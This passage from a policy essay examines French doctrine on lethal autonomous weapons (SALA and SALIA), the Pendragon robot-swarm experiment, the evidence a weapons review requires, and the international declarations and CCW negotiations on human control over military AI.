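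They call an operator who sets the conditions beforehand "on the loop", and say that SALIA already exist in the form of fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can redirect after launch. These missiles are a fair counterexample to the claim that losing contact with a weapon is new or always unacceptable. They are a weaker justification for a drone that searches for its own target, given Perrin's distinction between missiles and loitering munitions.

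The senators also argue that lethality loses its meaning when autonomous systems fight each other. That may be true of two drones over an empty sea, but elsewhere the software must first establish that the approaching object is a drone. The committee discusses the American Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect, classify and engage targets without human intervention. If such a system destroyed a non-hostile aircraft, investigators would have to ask who chose to use it there and whether that person knew the risks.

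General Patrick Alabergère, in *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat*, doubts that ethical limits will survive this kind of competition. He recalls that France first bought drones while refusing to arm them, then armed them as wars changed. This precedent is a good reason not to treat France's present position on SALA as permanent, though it does not prove that France will accept them.

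### Does SALIA already go too far?

Some critics think French doctrine draws the line in the wrong place. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that autonomous weapons effectively replace human life-and-death decisions with processes run by sensors, software and machines. The Defence Ethics Committee acknowledges that the ICRC would classify as autonomous some weapons that French doctrine calls semi-autonomous. France can therefore accept a drone as a SALIA even though the ICRC considers it an autonomous weapon that needs agreed limits.

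Christian Enemark makes a related criticism in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*. He argues that the British definition seems to cover only weapons controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI, and that people sometimes defend a weapon merely because it is not "fully autonomous". The French definition has much the same weakness. In a War on the Rocks article, a member of the French committee defends reserving the term for ethically unacceptable weapons. That is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that all other weapons are acceptable.

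Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs the technology centre at Ifri, a French institute of international relations, raises a broader challenge in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026). She argues that operators have too little time, and understand the software too poorly, to exercise real judgement, so even a person in the loop may have only "residual" control, in practice a veto. She also fears a gap in responsibility, because the "agent" that selected the target cannot be held to account.

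A commander may write an upstream order calmly, hours before the strike, so her point about time applies less to it. Her point about understanding applies more, because the commander has to predict how the software will behave in a scene nobody has observed yet. Alabergère expects nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap, because he thinks responsibility will spread along the chain from engineer to operator and that people will end up blaming the commander alone.

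French doctrine deliberately keeps the commander responsible, which formally addresses the responsibility gap. Whether this is fair depends on how much the commander could foresee. An order to strike a distinctive vehicle in a small, well-observed area over a short period seems defensible. The critics' case becomes much stronger as the area, duration and variety of targets increase, and the committee's conditions do not specify how far these can increase.

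### Pendragon

AMIAD and the army's future combat command are running Pendragon, which will test these distinctions in practice. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, the 2027 experiment is to involve about twenty machines that can cooperate autonomously. De Roucy-Rochegonde puts the number at about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones, and describes missions carried out in total autonomy. Le Gleut and colleagues' account is probably more reliable, because the senators drew on the ministry's description and AMIAD's written answers.

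Rondepierre's agency, AMIAD, is the lead integrator, so it has to make the machines work together. It told the senators that autonomous tactical reasoning would direct the machines and that the system would reassess this reasoning in real time. A SALIA can certainly change its route or formation, but it is less clear whether one machine can give another a new task.

Suppose a commander orders the unit to clear a hamlet, and a drone sees a mortar 300 metres outside the boundary. Under the committee's conditions, the drone may report the mortar, but it may not send an armed robot after it until the command approves. Engineers could check every task one machine passes to another against the boundary. Such a check would be harder to write for a vaguer order, such as "secure the crossroads", because the software would have to interpret what the commander meant.

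AMIAD also expects Pendragon's AI eventually to propose tactical options that are new to current doctrine. The army is still writing the doctrine and the scenarios for the trials. New tactics could be very valuable, but they are hard to reconcile with the committee's demand for tests tied to defined uses, because the army can't test a tactic before anyone has thought of it. If the AI only proposes, an officer can reject a strange plan, but this is a weaker safeguard if the robots must act on each new plan within seconds.

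The project also began with a broad operational ambition instead of a detailed specification, whereas the committee wants the risk analysis to start with the first statement of need. Starting broadly is a sensible way to experiment, but AMIAD would have to repeat the analysis as the design changes. In the project's favour, regiments and the Saint-Cyr military academy are supporting the trials, the kind of joint building Rondepierre recommends, and the ministry is keeping control of the overall architecture and the most critical functions.

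The ministry has funded the current experiments but has not decided how it would pay for a larger deployment. Le Gleut and colleagues want Pendragon to continue beyond 2027, possibly as a major armaments programme. Before then, the army would need to decide which of the new tactics a commander must approve each time and which the robots may use under an order given in advance.

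## International commitments and whether more rules are needed

In January 2025, Geneviève Darrieussecq asked Rondepierre whether international rules on military AI were possible, adding that the idea seemed a little illusory given how few existing rules states respect. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, he replied that, speaking personally, he was not certain that "we" needed more regulation, and that some of the international issues were beyond his remit and perhaps his competence.

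His opinion still carries some weight. AMIAD does not conduct negotiations, but it tells the ministries that consult it which proposals seem technically coherent.

### Controlling the software or its use

Rondepierre is doubtful partly because AI spreads easily. He said that anyone can now run complicated and powerful algorithms on their own computer, and that one motivated person could create a massive deepfake campaign. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which require mastery of a complex technology. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants but have little hope of finding every copy of a vehicle-recognition program.

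Pierre Fossier, scientific director of the defence company Thales, similarly told the Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich that building a crude SALA takes limited means. Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des affaires européennes*, uses this to argue for a treaty, because armed groups and criminals could build such weapons too.

Software is easy to copy, which is a good reason not to try to control who has it. This is a much weaker argument against regulating how armies use it, and Rondepierre seems to agree. He said that if regulation has to come, it will apply to uses, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian AI.

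### What a weapons review would have to prove

He also thinks existing law can cover much of what is needed. In his personal view, AI does not call weapons reviews into question, but it changes the kind of evidence a state must provide. He gave no example, but comparing a shell with a drone shows what he probably meant.

Lawyers assessing an artillery shell can rely on measurements that stay valid for years, but for the drone searching a wood for rocket launchers, they also need the software's error rate, which engineers have to establish in trials.

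Suppose the lawyers want 95% confidence that the drone mistakes fewer than one truck in a hundred for a launcher. A drone with an error rate of exactly 1% would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a mistake, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The engineers therefore need about 300 faultless trials. To show an error rate below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. The result applies only to trucks and conditions like those in the trials, and the engineers might have to repeat the trials after a software update.

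The legal question stays the same, which supports Rondepierre. But Pribetich warns that some machine-learning systems behave differently depending on their data and conditions, which makes their effects hard to anticipate. Lawyers can at least judge the version that soldiers will use if engineers freeze the software before the trials. If the weapon keeps learning in service, though, the evidence from those trials may go out of date without anyone noticing, and Rondepierre's confidence would be hard to justify.

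States also conduct their own weapons reviews and do not have to publish the results. Even an excellent French review therefore does little to reassure other countries, and France learns nothing from it about Russian drones.

### The declarations France has endorsed

France has supported several international texts on military AI, none of them legally binding. The oldest is a set of eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states adopted in UN talks in 2019. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Jordan Guitton, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National, told Pribetich's committee that 87 states back the principles, including the United States, China and Russia.

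The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced three more texts:

- In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action. They agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions when using military AI.
- In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, but China stayed out. The signatories accepted that appropriate human involvement must continue, including human judgement and control over the use of force.
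- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and both the United States and China declined. It covers human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training.

Support fell as the texts became more specific. That is a bad sign for hopes that voluntary declarations will gradually turn into law, although the change of government in Washington probably explains part of the fall.

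The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia. It is the most practical of these texts. Governments undertake to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, use auditable methods, and train personnel to avoid automation bias. They should also define each system's uses, test it for those uses, and have safeguards against unintended behaviour, such as the ability to deactivate it, though a drone with jammed communications would have to deactivate itself.

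France hosted the most recent initiative devoted specifically to weapons. On 11 February 2025, thirteen days after Rondepierre's hearing, about 26 states endorsed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, but the United States, China and Russia did not. The signatories said they would not authorise life-and-death decisions by a weapon operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Parly had promised very nearly the same thing in 2019, so the declaration changed little for France. It is useful mainly because it got other governments to make the same promise, though most of them were already fairly close to the French position.

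### Two categories in the UN talks

The negotiations that could produce binding law take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. This 1980 treaty has 128 states parties and deals with particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, in separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, on France's initiative.

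In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed dividing autonomous weapons into two classes. States would prohibit those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, roughly the SALA of French doctrine. They would regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions (France's SALIA) by requiring appropriate human control, respect for international humanitarian law and measures to reduce risks.

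France would give up almost nothing under the prohibition, because its forces do not want SALA. The regulation matters more, because it would apply to a drone acting on an upstream order and probably to Pendragon. Its effect would depend on what states agreed to call appropriate control.

### Where the talks stand

In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair developed a draft known as the rolling text. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on that basis, and by September 2026 more than 70 supported doing so.

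The experts agreed on their set of elements that month. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. France was not one of the seven. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador preparing this part of the review conference, suggested a slower timetable, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) adds in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, and takes this as evidence of broad support for international controls.

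The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) describes a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry was more positive. It welcomed a mandate to start drafting an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

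Both descriptions can be accurate, because states may now work on a text but have not agreed that it will be binding. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted a large majority of the convention's members in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Ziegler quotes an account that names the United States among the opponents.

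### What French deputies want

Pribetich's report, dated 17 June 2026, accompanied a resolution urging France and the European Union to support a binding treaty. The National Assembly's European affairs committee adopted a version of it, but such resolutions do not bind the government.

Pribetich considers the French distinction between SALA and SALIA too formal. Once a treaty fixed a threshold, he argues, states could build weapons just below it and keep the ability to increase the weapons' autonomy quickly in wartime. He would rather have negotiators judge whether human control is real by considering how much the operator knows, how much time the operator has, whether the operator can actually interrupt or change what the system does, and how predictable the system is.

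Rondepierre's jammed drone does badly on the ability to interrupt, but it could do well on predictability if its order limited it to one wood for twenty minutes. Pribetich does not say whether doing well on one criterion can make up for doing badly on another. A treaty would have to specify this before engineers could design systems to comply with it.

The parties in the committee disagreed more about where to negotiate than about whether people should control lethal force. Constance Le Grip, from President Macron's party, supported working towards a binding instrument within the CCW. Her group wanted the resolution to restate the SALA–SALIA distinction, regulate uses and avoid obstructing research. Guitton also wanted human control, but preferred French diplomats to lead in forums that include the great powers, without a common European position.

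Aurélien Saintoul, of the left-wing La France insoumise, had asked Rondepierre in 2025 whether AMIAD advised on these negotiations. He now accused France of hypocrisy for confining the subject to the CCW, where states that refuse regulation give others an excuse not to act. The criticism has some force, because supporting a treaty commits France to little in a forum where Russia or the United States will probably block it. The landmine and cluster munition treaties came from separate negotiations among willing states, and France joined both treaties. But a treaty negotiated that way would probably leave out the countries whose autonomous weapons worry France most.

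The debate also exposed some confusion about French doctrine. Saintoul said it guaranteed a human "in the loop" for every weapon, and Pribetich writes that a human still makes the final decision to engage in a SALIA. But the Defence Ethics Committee's definition allows a SALIA to fire without anyone approving the individual shot. Deputies may therefore think France has promised more than it actually has.

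### Would a treaty help?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argues that binding rules would give designers more clarity, avoid expensive redesigns, reduce legal risk and encourage common standards. It wants to prevent the use of only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, but its list of weapons to prohibit is longer than France's. It has long recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict.

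Pribetich also argues on strategic grounds that, without common rules, each state has a reason to increase autonomy because it fears that others will. He points to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and argues that a treaty can change the behaviour of armies and manufacturers even in countries that have not joined. Landmines are cheap and easy to make, so their case shows that a treaty can still be worthwhile when a technology spreads.

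But the landmine ban also shows how fragile such a treaty can be. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from it when they decided they might need mines against Russia. The American government makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. It warned in submissions to the review conference that a binding treaty would leave the field open to adversaries who ignored it, according to *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. The French senators who oppose adding more norms have much the same worry.

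Verification is probably the hardest problem. A software update could turn a drone that needs human approval into one that does not, and someone inspecting the aircraft would see no difference. Pribetich's warning about states building just below a threshold therefore also counts against the treaty he wants. Limits on the type of target, the area or the duration of an attack would be somewhat easier to check, because investigators can sometimes establish afterwards what a weapon hit and where. If states negotiate binding rules, these limits seem a better starting point than a general requirement of human control.

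### Does Rondepierre disagree with the state?

Rondepierre told the deputies that much could still be done with the existing rules. His doubt about the need for more fits the voluntary declarations fairly well, since they mostly repeat commitments that France had already made. France could sign all of these declarations without AMIAD having to change much.

Pribetich lists France among the European states that have supported a binding instrument, and Le Grip's group endorsed the idea in June 2026. Rondepierre was unsure in 2025 that more regulation was necessary, so his view was less favourable to new rules than the French position they describe. But he did not oppose a treaty, and he explicitly deferred to others on the international questions. His preference for regulating uses is also compatible with much of France's proposal.

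A conflict could arise over the details. If the 2028 text required someone to be able to stop every weapon until impact, France would have to give up some of the upstream orders that Rondepierre described, or insist on an exception for jamming. If the text required only a clear order and tested limits on board the weapon, AMIAD would already be doing much of what the text required.
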